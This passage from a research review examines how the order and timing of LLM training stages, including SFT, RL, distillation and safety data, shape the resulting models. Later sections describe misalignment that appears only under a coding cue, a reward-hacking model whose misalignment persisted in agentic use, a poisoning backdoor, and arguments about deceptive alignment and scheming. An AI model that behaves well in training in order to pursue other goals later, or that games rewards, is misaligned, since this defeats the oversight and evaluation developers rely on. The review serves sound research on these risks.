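Sweeney's high accuracy is compatible with this, because Sweeney predicted only which order would be better, and a forecast can have the right sign even when its size is badly wrong. The experiments also differed in their tasks and in which parameters they trained. Some features of the bracket do seem to carry over between samples. A third paper, *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026), converted the bracket into a score for each token in the vocabulary, showing which predictions the order of training should affect most. Brackets from separate batches shared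 82–99% of their top 20 tokens, compared with 35–49% for random changes to the parameters. The bracket's effect on a model's outputs may therefore be more stable than its direction in parameter space, but nobody has run both tests on the same models.

### From single steps to whole stages

A training stage can last thousands of steps, far beyond the range where the formula is accurate. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested whether the bracket is still informative over a longer run. Small image classifiers learned one pair of classes and then another, with roughly 370 to 470 steps of plain gradient descent on the second pair. Kwapong averaged the bracket's length over the first 20 of those steps and compared it with the final effect of order on the first task's loss.

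The rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.83 in networks that had learned the first task well, with an average accuracy of 97–99%. In a network that had reached only 78%, it was 0.03 or 0.29, depending on the setup. The first task's gradient was still large in that network, so training on the second task could directly raise the first task's loss, a first-order effect that the bracket leaves out. Language models rarely finish learning their training data, so the 78% case is a better guide to them.

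The correlation also concerns the size of the order effect. Which order was better for the first task was fairly predictable, since a network usually does best on whatever it learned last. Kwapong found that the order effect was almost identical to ordinary forgetting, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00, and notes that this is nearly true by construction.

Advice based on small steps can be wrong for whole training stages. *Commute Your Domains* shows that mixing two datasets is not locally optimal whenever the bracket affects the target loss. For very small steps, mixing ends about halfway between the two orders, so one of the orders must do better. Suppose the target in the one-parameter example is the total loss, L_A + L_B. After one step on each dataset, the total is 1.402 with A first and 1.430 with B first, while a single step on the summed loss gives 1.415, so training on A first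 is better than mixing. At convergence, however, the total is 2 with A first, 4 with B first and 1.33 with mixing, because each separate stage ends at the optimum of its own loss, whereas mixing minimizes the total.

The derivation assumes that L_A and L_B are the same functions in both orders. This assumption fails for reinforcement learning (RL), because moving an RL stage changes the answers it trains on. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney avoided this problem by fixing the answers in advance, but the method did not transfer to other sets of answers.

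The bracket is therefore most useful for explaining why order can matter and for comparing short runs under plain gradient descent. Developers can't currently use it to determine whether safety training should come before or after a full stage of RL, and would need to train the model in both orders to find out.

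## Experiments on the timing and order of stages

Experiments on whole training stages make three kinds of comparison, which are easy to confuse:

- A reversal test compares training on A then B with training on B then A.
- A mixing test compares training on A then B with training on both together.
- A preparation test keeps a later stage C fixed and compares A then C with B then C.

Only a reversal test isolates the effect of order, because both models receive the same training in different orders. In a preparation test, the models also differ in what they learned, since one was trained on A and the other on B. If A trains a model on algebra and B trains it on poetry, the model that gets A then C will probably score higher on a mathematics test than the model that gets B then C, even if order has no effect.

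### SFT and RL in both orders

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes SFT followed by RL as the dominant arrangement for reasoning models. One reason for this order is that SFT is more stable than RL and faster, since RL requires the model to write complete answers before each update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, reports an uneventful SFT run that cut the loss from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps. Another reason is that RL needs a model that can already attempt the task. In *ACLArena* (2026), a study of AI agents, applying RL to search tasks without SFT led to more responses that were badly formatted or cut off. These are good reasons to do some SFT first, but they don't show what happens when the same SFT comes last.

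Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, ran a reversal test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| SFT only | 47.3% |
| RL only | 49.4% |
| SFT → RL | 52.5% |
| RL → SFT | 37.4% |

Running SFT first gave an average score 15.1 points higher than running RL first, and it was better on all five benchmarks, by 7.3 to 22.4 points. By the earlier formula, the interaction between SFT and RL is −10.2 points with SFT first and −25.3 with RL first. So even in the better order, the two stages together gained much less than the sum of their separate gains.

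The model trained with RL and then SFT scored 9.9 points lower than the one trained with SFT only, which scored about 47%, so the earlier RL seems to have made SFT less effective. A model usually does best on whatever it learned last, but if SFT had simply overwritten the effects of RL, the two models should have scored about the same. Fu and colleagues explain the gap by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. RL left the model with very low entropy. When SFT began, entropy jumped and accuracy dropped sharply, and entropy levelled off after about 90 steps. They conclude that RL reduces a model's capacity to learn from later training. The measurements fit this explanation but don't test it, because the researchers didn't vary entropy separately from the rest of the RL stage. Adding a penalty for moving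 away from the RL checkpoint raised the final score only to 38.3%.

The result may also depend on the source of the SFT examples. These often come from other models, so SFT can pull a model away from the style of reasoning that RL has just reinforced. Examples taken from the model's own successful answers might do less damage. DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage avoided this problem by restarting from the base model, but K2-Horizon's largest model finished with SFT after RL.

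Fu and colleagues also found that training on the sum of the SFT and RL losses was more efficient than SFT followed by RL. Their full method, which also adjusts the balance between the losses according to entropy, averaged 59.1% on the same benchmarks. Its 6.6-point advantage over SFT followed by RL therefore reflects both the mixing and the adjusted weights.

### What the non-decoupling theorems prove

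Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue mathematically that SFT and RL interfere with each other in either order. Both theorems concern damage to the earlier stage's objective.

For SFT followed by RL, they assume that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution, that rewards are bounded, and that SFT has matched the distribution of its training answers exactly. RL then finds the exact maximum of the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how strongly RL penalises the distance. The solution has a known form:

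p_RL(y | x) = p_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over the SFT data shows that RL raises the SFT loss by

C = average over x of [ log Z(x) − r̄(x)/β ]

where r̄(x) is the mean reward of the SFT answers to x. This amount is never negative. Suppose half the SFT answers to every prompt earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0. The loss per answer then rises by 0.12 if β is 1 and by 4.3 if β is 0.1.

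But C is zero if all the SFT answers to a prompt earn the same reward. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any damage when a developer keeps only correct solutions for SFT and then rewards correctness in RL. Where C is positive, the result is not very surprising, because a model that matches the data exactly already has the lowest possible loss on it. Any change in its answers to those prompts must raise the loss.

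For RL followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues assume that RL has reached a local maximum of the average reward and that SFT moves the model by a KL divergence between a and A. Their proof also requires the reward to fall by at least λ times that divergence, so SFT lowers the reward by at least aλ. The requirement about λ doesn't follow from the other assumptions, although they present it as a consequence. For example, a model can shift probability between two equally good answers without losing any reward. The requirement also comes close to assuming the conclusion. A weaker result in the same paper needs only an upper limit B on the divergence, and it allows SFT to raise the reward by as much as R√(2B), where R is the largest possible reward.

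Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether sentences are grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose above the original model's. When SFT followed RL, accuracy ended at about 67%, compared with about 69% before any training. Because they report a different metric for each order, the experiment doesn't show which order produces the better classifier.

Stages can interfere in this way without their order mattering. If stage A always raises a parameter by 0.1 and stage B always lowers it by 0.1, each cancels the other's change, but both orders end at the same value. The theorems are compatible with either a large effect of order, as in Fu and colleagues' test, or no effect.

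### Preparing a model for distillation

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, mainly ran preparation tests. OPD is on-policy distillation, and in their version the teacher's score for each token that the student writes is

log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

Training makes tokens with a positive score more probable and tokens with a negative score less probable. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.2, the score is −0.92. The average score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, so a higher average means the student more closely matches the teacher on text the student writes.

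The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was Qwen3-14B, which scored 42.1% on average over six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. Acikgoz and colleagues prepared copies of the student in different ways and then distilled each from the same teacher:

| Preparation | Before distillation | After distillation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 29.2% | +10.3 |
| 25 steps of SFT | 30.7% | 29.2% | −1.5 |
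| 75 steps of SFT | 31.3% | 34.7% | +3.4 |
| 150 steps of SFT | 33.4% | 35.3% | +1.9 |
| 348 steps of SFT | 33.9% | 34.5% | +0.6 |
| RLVR | 38.5% | 28.4% | −10.1 |

They report that a brief SFT warm-up improved distillation from 33.6% to 35.4%, but these are the highest scores during each run. The difference at the end is larger, 29.2% against 35.3%, because the student without the warm-up lost accuracy after its peak. Part of this difference may come from the limit on the length of training answers. The 29.2% matches the average of three runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, whereas the runs with warmed-up students allowed 8,192.

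The SFT warm-up improved the final model but reduced the gain from distillation. Distillation raised accuracy by 10.3 points without SFT and by 1.9 points after 150 steps of SFT, an interaction of −8.4 points. Extending the warm-up beyond 75 steps made little difference to the final score.

After RLVR, distillation lowered the student's score instead of raising it, which is a crossover interaction. The student had the highest score of any before distillation and lost 10.1 points during it. It finished 0.8 points below the student with no preparation, so distillation seems to have erased nearly everything RLVR had added.

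The teacher was still 3.6 points ahead of the student at the start, so a weak teacher doesn't explain the fall. The reverse KL divergence, which distillation is meant to reduce, kept falling while accuracy fell, so resembling the teacher token by token evidently doesn't ensure that the student solves problems as well as the teacher does. A negative score also lowers the probability of a token without indicating what to write instead. If RLVR has taught the student a successful method that the teacher rarely uses, distillation may suppress that method before the student has learned another. Acikgoz and colleagues did not establish the mechanism, though, and a developer would also want to see the result with more than one teacher.

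### Combining a warm-up with a better teacher

RLVR was much more useful when applied to the teacher. It raised the teacher's accuracy from 42.1% to about 57%, and students distilled from the improved teacher scored much higher. Acikgoz and colleagues then combined this with the SFT warm-up:

| | Original teacher | Teacher improved by RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 29.2% | 42.2% |
| SFT warm-up | 35.3% | 43.8% |

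The warm-up adds 6.1 points with the original teacher (29.2% to 35.3%) and 1.6 with the improved one (42.2% to 43.8%), so the interaction is −4.5 points. It is also negative on the odds scale, because the warm-up multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.32 with the original teacher and by 1.07 with the improved one. The paper's headline result is the full rise from 29.2% to 43.8%, but the improved teacher alone provides 13.0 of those 14.6 points.

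The interaction is probably too large to be noise. Three runs with the original teacher and no warm-up had a standard deviation of 0.63 points. If single runs in the other cells vary as much, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.2 points. The remaining 1.6-point benefit of the warm-up is less certain because it is less than two standard errors.

However, the four cells aren't a clean factorial experiment. In the combined recipe, the student warmed up for 75 steps on the improved teacher's solutions, whereas the 35.3% for the warm-up alone matches the run with 150 steps on the original teacher's solutions. Using the 75-step run instead changes the interaction to −3.9 points, but no run separates the effect of the new solutions from that of the new teacher.

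The same paper tests, on a small scale, whether the order of teacher checkpoints matters. Acikgoz and colleagues took four checkpoints from the teacher's RLVR run and used each for a round of SFT and distillation on a 1.7-billion-parameter student. When the checkpoints were used from earliest to latest, the student ended at 21.4% on four mathematics benchmarks. In the reverse order, it started at 19.8% and did not keep improving. Each order was run only once, and many of the student's answers reached the length limit, so the evidence favoring the earliest-to-latest order is only suggestive. On the full set of seven benchmarks, even the best of these multi-round students scored 0.9 points below one trained with a single stage of distillation.

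### Equal accuracy before RL, unequal accuracy after it

A comparison of ways to prepare models for a fixed training stage is more informative if the models start that stage with equal scores. Acikgoz and colleagues prepared students with either SFT or OPD and then trained them all with the same RLVR. The two groups of 4-billion-parameter students had similar accuracy before RLVR, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps, the OPD group scored 38.5–43.1% and the SFT group scored 33.4–36.8%.

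Every OPD checkpoint therefore finished above every SFT checkpoint. The range within each group comes from checkpoints saved at different points of preparation, not from repeated runs, so it understates the uncertainty. OPD also used four sampled answers per question, compared with one stored solution for SFT. In two smaller students, OPD checkpoints finished ahead by smaller margins, but they were already ahead when RLVR started, so these results don't show that OPD made RLVR more effective.

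Differences in entropy don't explain the result, because some SFT checkpoints had higher entropy than the OPD ones and still had worse final results. OPD's advantage may not be general. Acikgoz and colleagues cite a study by Jianxiong Shen of models that process images and text, in which OPD before RL led to no better final result than SFT did.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows more clearly what a score can leave out, using artificial arithmetic. It replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model couldn't rely on familiar sums. Each problem includes a list of operations. In half the problems, the model is given the starting number and has to find the result, and in the rest it is given the result and has to find the starting number. The model can solve either kind by applying the operations in order (forward) or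 by undoing them from the end (backward), but each method suits one kind of problem much better.

They used SFT to teach three versions of the model, and then applied the same RL to each, on harder problems:

| Solutions in the SFT data | After SFT, problems with 2–5 operations | After RL, problems with 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
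| Forward and backward | about 80% | at least 95% |

The first two versions reached 80% by solving nearly all of one kind of problem and 55–65% of the other. The version with both methods chose between them at random, so it often picked the unsuitable one. RL taught it to match the method to the problem, which the other versions couldn't do because each had only one method. The problems used after RL were harder, so the lower figures there don't show that RL did harm. The pattern held across three training seeds.

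Studies disagree about how long SFT should last before RL. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a study of agents that navigate software screens, compared starting RL after one to five passes through the SFT data. The model with one pass had the lowest reward at first and the highest at the end, which the paper attributes to its more varied behaviour. In contrast, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of learning and finds that a longer SFT stage improves the best accuracy RL can eventually reach, with diminishing returns. More SFT could help when it adds methods that RL can choose between, and hurt when it narrows the model to one. In either case, the SFT checkpoint with the highest score may not be the best one for starting RL.

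### Mixing harmful data with benign data, or training on benign data afterwards

Harmful examples in training data may already be diluted with good ones, or developers can train on good ones afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests both cases, with insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, as the harmful data and ordinary helpful chat as the benign data. The paper fine-tunes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 either on mixtures of the two or on insecure code followed by chat, with three seeds per condition.

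Each model answered eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. It then answered them again with a coding cue, a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The cue contains no harmful request, but it resembles the insecure-code examples.

| Model | Training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mixture, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
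| GPT-4o | Mixture, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mixture, 20% insecure code | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mixture, 90% insecure code | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, mixing and sequencing give almost the same result for GPT-4o. With the cue, the misalignment rate is about 54 times as high for the 20% mixture as for the sequence. A developer who ran only the standard questions would conclude that the two approaches worked equally well.

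A likely explanation is that training on a mixture of code and chat examples teaches the model to tell them apart, because it can fit both by behaving badly only in contexts that look like code. When insecure code comes alone, the model has no contrast to learn from, so the bad behaviour spreads to ordinary conversation, where later chat examples can correct it. This resembles the regression model of Clarke and colleagues, in which clean examples shift a trait onto its trigger. The insecure-code result differs in that the average misalignment rate with the cue present rose with the share of insecure code, so adding benign data did not strengthen the hidden behaviour overall.

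For individual questions, the rate of misaligned answers did not always rise with the share of insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o what it would wish for if it could have anything, the rate fell at some points as the share increased. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

The 0.41% still matters because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same cue. Most of the remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The comparison with the mixtures isn't exact, since the researchers designed the two experiments separately and didn't match the amount of each kind of data. The sequential models also trained on the full insecure-code dataset before any chat data, so they may have been further from normal behaviour when the chat stage began, which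 would make their low final rate more impressive.

Later benign training can be much less effective if it doesn't cover the contexts where the harmful behaviour appears. Dubiński and colleagues point to an experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had become misaligned through reward hacking. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model acted as an agent. Later benign training is therefore not a dependable repair, and whichever schedule a developer uses, tests need to include prompts that resemble the suspect data.

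The experiment did not test the reverse order, with the chat data first and the insecure code second. Ordinary experiments on emergent misalignment come close to this test, because GPT-4o has already had extensive benign training when researchers fine-tune it on insecure code. It still becomes misaligned, even without a cue. This suggests that benign data protects much better when it comes after the harmful data than before it.

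### When to introduce safety data in pretraining

Developers can also choose when to introduce a kind of data within a single stage. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Each model began with data that raters had classed as safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, the researchers added modified versions of harmful web text. They rewrote some passages to explain why the content was dangerous and turned others into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. For one set of models, they also added a special tag to harmful passages. A comparison model, labelled 100%, trained only on the data rated safe.

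The tag makes a safer way of generating text possible. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most probable ones. The alternative, SafeBeam, develops ten continuations in parallel and discards the half that the model considers most likely to lead to the tag. Sam and colleagues measured how often harmful prompts succeeded, and found that the best time to start depended on both the decoding method and the test:

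| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with an optimised attack suffix | little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the tag. Starting at 0% usually helps, perhaps because the model has longer to learn what the tag means. Consistent with this, simple classifiers separated safe from harmful text more accurately in the internal activity of models that had started early. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that safety lessons last better once a model has learned basic language, but they haven't tested this. It is also unclear why SafeBeam resisted the optimised attacks better with a later start.

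These results can't separate timing from amount. The interventions were part of the mix for all 600 billion tokens when they started at 0%, 480 billion when they started at 20%, and 240 billion when they started at 60%. Sam and colleagues argue that amount can't be the whole explanation because models with more safety data were not consistently safer, but the best amount could lie somewhere in the middle. In the German backdoor experiment, for example, the effect rose and then fell as the share of poisoned data increased, with no change in timing. The late variants in *Alignment Pretraining* also can't separate timing from amount. Sam and colleagues' error bars appear to cover repeated sampling of answers but not repeated pretraining, so chance differences between single runs could account for some of the smaller gaps.

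Timing made little difference to average capability. The models that started at 0%, 20% and 60% averaged 37.2%, 36.7% and 35.6% over seven benchmarks, and the model trained only on safe data averaged 36.1%. The exception was the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, where the score fell from 12.7% with a start at 0% to 5.8% with a start at 60%. The modified web text may have contained facts that the safe data lacked, in which case this drop, too, was caused by the amount of modified text rather than its timing.

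A cleaner test would train every model on the same 240 billion tokens with interventions and the same 360 billion without, varying only whether the interventions come at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The effects of interventions at the end would still have less time to fade, so the researchers would need to test all the models again after the same long period of further training.

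## Path dependence and whether early differences last

An early difference between two training runs can fade, persist or grow as training continues. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. These details include the order of the data, the training seed and any temporary change that the developer later undoes.

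Their article breaks the idea into several strands, including these:

| Strand | Question |
|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Do runs that differ only in the seed produce different models? |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Do two teams with nearly the same recipe get different models? |
| Distinct stable outcomes | Do the finished models fall into a few separate types, and does a run stay in its type? |
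| Survival of early circuits | Do mechanisms that form early remain in the finished model? |
| Early prediction | Does a checkpoint from the middle of training predict the finished model? |
| Early intervention | Does a temporary change early in training alter the finished model? |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these strands occur together but offer no proof, and it is easy to construct a case where they don't. One such case is a model with one parameter θ and the loss (θ² − 1)²/4, which has two equally good minima, at 1 and −1. The seed sets the starting value between 0.4 and 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.1. Every run ends at 1, so a researcher comparing seeds would find no path dependence.

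Now suppose the developer adds θ to the loss for the first few steps, which pushes the parameter down, and then removes that term. From a start of 0.5, six such steps bring the parameter to 0.07, and it still ends at 1, as it would have without the added term. A seventh step brings it to −0.02, and it ends at −1 however long training continues. With ten such steps, every run ends at −1.

A commenter on the article reported a similar result in a small neural network. Penalizing large parameters for only about the first 100 steps gave a different decision boundary from never penalizing them, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps. Another commenter had argued that the consistency of repeated runs was strong evidence against path dependence. The first commenter replied that a simple intervention can produce an outcome that random seeds would reach only once in 10¹⁵ runs. The second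 accepted this but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path doesn't affect the outcome in the runs that training normally produces. They disagreed only about the term. Experiments that vary only the seed can't settle whether early interventions work.

Different seeds can also give different models without early differences deciding the outcome. If chance events late in training decide between two outcomes, no early checkpoint predicts which one a run will reach.

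### The case for each view

Early structure could last if a feature learned early works well enough to remove the gradient that would have built an alternative. If it does last, developers can inspect a model's goals partway through training, while the model is still fairly simple, and expect both their findings and any early corrections to hold. But laboratories might have to copy one another's safe training recipes very exactly.

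*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) supports this view by citing copies of the language model BERT that sometimes generalised in completely different ways after fine-tuning on the same data. Repeated RL runs also often differ, with some learning the task and others learning almost nothing.

If path dependence is low, a developer can largely ignore the history of a run and ask which solution best fits the data and the training method's general biases, such as a bias towards simple solutions. Safety results would carry over between laboratories that used similar training setups. But a mid-training check would be of little use, because the model could reorganise late in training and replace whatever the check had found.

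Hubinger's main example is grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic makes no visible progress towards a general solution for a long time, then converges on the exact algorithm. Hubinger also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as randomly sampling initial parameters and keeping only the samples that fit the data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) followed six seeds of each of three architectures through 73 checkpoints and found that their behaviour changed in similar phases.

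These findings concern different strands of path dependence, so they don't really conflict. The BERT result is about variance across seeds, and the grokking result is about whether early circuits survive. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022, but considered high path dependence plausible too and allowed for cases in between.

### Why deceptive alignment depends on the path

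Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical failure in which a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. In training, it would behave like a model with the intended goal, so the training data alone can't determine which of the two emerges. Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is likely under both views, but for different reasons.

When path dependence is high, the order in which the model learns things determines the outcome. Suppose a developer wants an agent to collect coins, but early training gives it the rougher goal of collecting round gold objects. If training corrects this goal before the agent understands that it is in training, deception would bring no extra reward, and the agent keeps the correct goal. If the agent understands this first, extending the rough goal into the indefinite future would immediately improve its score, because it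 would then do whatever training rewards in order to collect gold objects later. Its score would then no longer depend on its goal, so gradient steps would stop correcting the goal. Hubinger considers this second order more likely for complex tasks, since much of the early improvement comes from learning how the world works.

If path dependence is low, only the properties of the finished models matter. Hubinger argues that simplicity favours deception, because a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, whereas an aligned model has to represent the intended goal or where to find it. Speed counts against deception, because a deceptive model must keep working out what training rewards.

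In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith stresses that arguments about the order of learning are relevant only if that order has a lasting influence. Otherwise, further training could turn an early schemer into a faster model that simply seeks reward, or an early reward-seeker into a simpler schemer. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.)

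If the order has a lasting influence, developers could try to correct a model's goals before it understands its situation. Carlsmith doubts they would have much time, because pretraining on text may already bring a model close to that understanding, and developers may not know when the model reaches it. Carlsmith also questions the step in which the goal becomes long-term. Gradient descent makes small changes that each have to improve the reward, and it is unclear why a slightly longer time horizon would increase the reward.

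### Equal after post-training, unequal later

Several experiments have tested whether a model's history affects later training in ways that its current behaviour doesn't reveal, though none has settled the argument about deception. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, and in some runs they mixed in part of a music dataset. They then trained every model on the music data until its loss stopped improving, before fine-tuning it on chemistry.

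Before the final chemistry stage, the models had nearly the same loss on music, whatever share of the data they had seen in pretraining. After it, the models with more early exposure had consistently lower loss on music. A developer who compared the models before the chemistry stage would have found no reason to prefer early exposure.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music data in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music example once, either in pretraining or in post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining raised the loss on music before the chemistry stage but lowered it afterward, so the total amount of data can't explain the benefit. This is a crossover interaction between data placement and the later fine-tuning. However, the early examples were diluted with web text, so the experiment doesn't separate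 the effect of timing from that of mixing.

Feng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a two-layer linear network. If a and b are the weights for one feature in the two layers and σ is the value that their product should reach, the loss and its gradients are

L = (ab − σ)²/2,  ∂L/∂a = (ab − σ)b,  ∂L/∂b = (ab − σ)a

When a and b are both zero, both gradients are zero, and the feature never develops. In this model, pretraining on web text alone leaves music-specific features at zero. Post-training can then fit music only by altering features shared with other tasks, and later chemistry training overwrites those changes. Early exposure to music moves the music-specific features away from zero, and they survive chemistry training because chemistry data don't activate them.

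Real networks rarely have weights at exactly zero, so the theory probably overstates how hard it is to build new features later. The benefit did appear in all four combinations of post-training and fine-tuning data tested, including instruction following, and in models with a billion parameters. But the researchers measured loss, not behaviour, and did not test later preference training or RL.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a comparable safety experiment on refusals in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens and trained six copies for another 500 million tokens, each on a different kind of text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six then had identical SFT, which taught them to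 refuse harmful requests, followed by DPO on general preference data.

After SFT, the web and safety copies differed by only about one point on refusal, capability and instruction following, and the safety copy was never ahead. DPO then removed different amounts of refusal, in percentage points:

| Test | Refusal lost by the web copy | Refusal lost by the safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
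| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The average difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds for the later stages. The safety copy also lost less refusal when the researchers replaced DPO with RL on a simple arithmetic task. The other four kinds of text gave little or no protection.

Lu and colleagues also ran a reversal test, training on 500 million tokens each of safety text and filtered web text in both orders. When the safety text came last, its protection could survive SFT and DPO, but web text placed straight after the safety text undid that protection. This is path dependence, but it gives little support to the idea that the earliest influences are the strongest.

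The protection also shrank to almost nothing when the safety text was only a few hundredths of a percent of prior training, compared with about 1% in the main experiment. If the protection depends on that share, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text, which nobody has tried in this setup.

### When more pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune

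Longer pretraining can also change how a model responds to later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned checkpoints from OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one from 2.3 trillion, and did about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion.

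All these checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as amount of pretraining. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Longer pretraining led to more damage both when they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters and when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate.

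Their analysis of a linear network suggests why. Training learns strong features before weak ones, and learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by at least

σ(2dγ² − σ)

where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Once training reaches features weaker than 2dγ², each new one makes the disturbed network worse, even though it improves the undisturbed one.

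Retuning the learning rate removed part of the problem. With the best rate for each checkpoint, longer pretraining eventually worsened performance on the fine-tuning task in two of six cases, and loss on ordinary web text still worsened in four. A lower rate could preserve the model's existing abilities, but it sometimes reduced performance on the new task.

The researchers did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the problem may mainly affect small models with very long training. The problem also does not apply to every later stage of training. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining gained more from RL.

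### Reverting towards pretraining

Safety training often wears off when someone fine-tunes the model further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this to "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behaviour learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a compressor with limited capacity, most of which goes to its largest datasets. Under their assumptions, training on a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

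In one experiment, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. This rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. Because the later answers were unsafe, the decline alone doesn't show that the models were returning to their pretrained behavior. The more surprising result is that extra safe training made the final models less safe, which simple imitation of the unsafe answers doesn't explain.

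Ji and colleagues also saved checkpoints at three points during SFT and trained them on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later checkpoint learned from an earlier one than the reverse, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. They conclude that moving back towards the original model is easier than moving further from it. But the lowest possible loss on sampled answers is their entropy, so the gap might only mean that the later checkpoints' answers were more varied. Subtracting the entropy from the loss would give a fairer test. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples, and proposes that those furthest from an aligned model's own predictions contribute most to the reversion.

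The theory behind elasticity implies low path dependence. It describes a model fitted to all its datasets together, so the amount of each dataset matters but the order doesn't. This may explain, to a first approximation, why the effects of a small safety dataset are fragile. It can't explain why the same safety text protected refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiment only when it came last.

### How much common pipelines forget

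If elasticity is right, knowledge from pretraining should survive post-training much better than safety training survives further fine-tuning. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models, one from before a later training stage and one from after, on about 100 sets of questions. They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the stage and incorrectly after. An average score can hide such losses, because a model that forgets 10% of the answers and learns another 10% keeps the same score.

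Lucky guesses complicate the count. Two models that guess independently on yes-or-no questions would appear to forget 25% of the answers, with no knowledge to lose. For questions with k options, the researchers therefore subtract

(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

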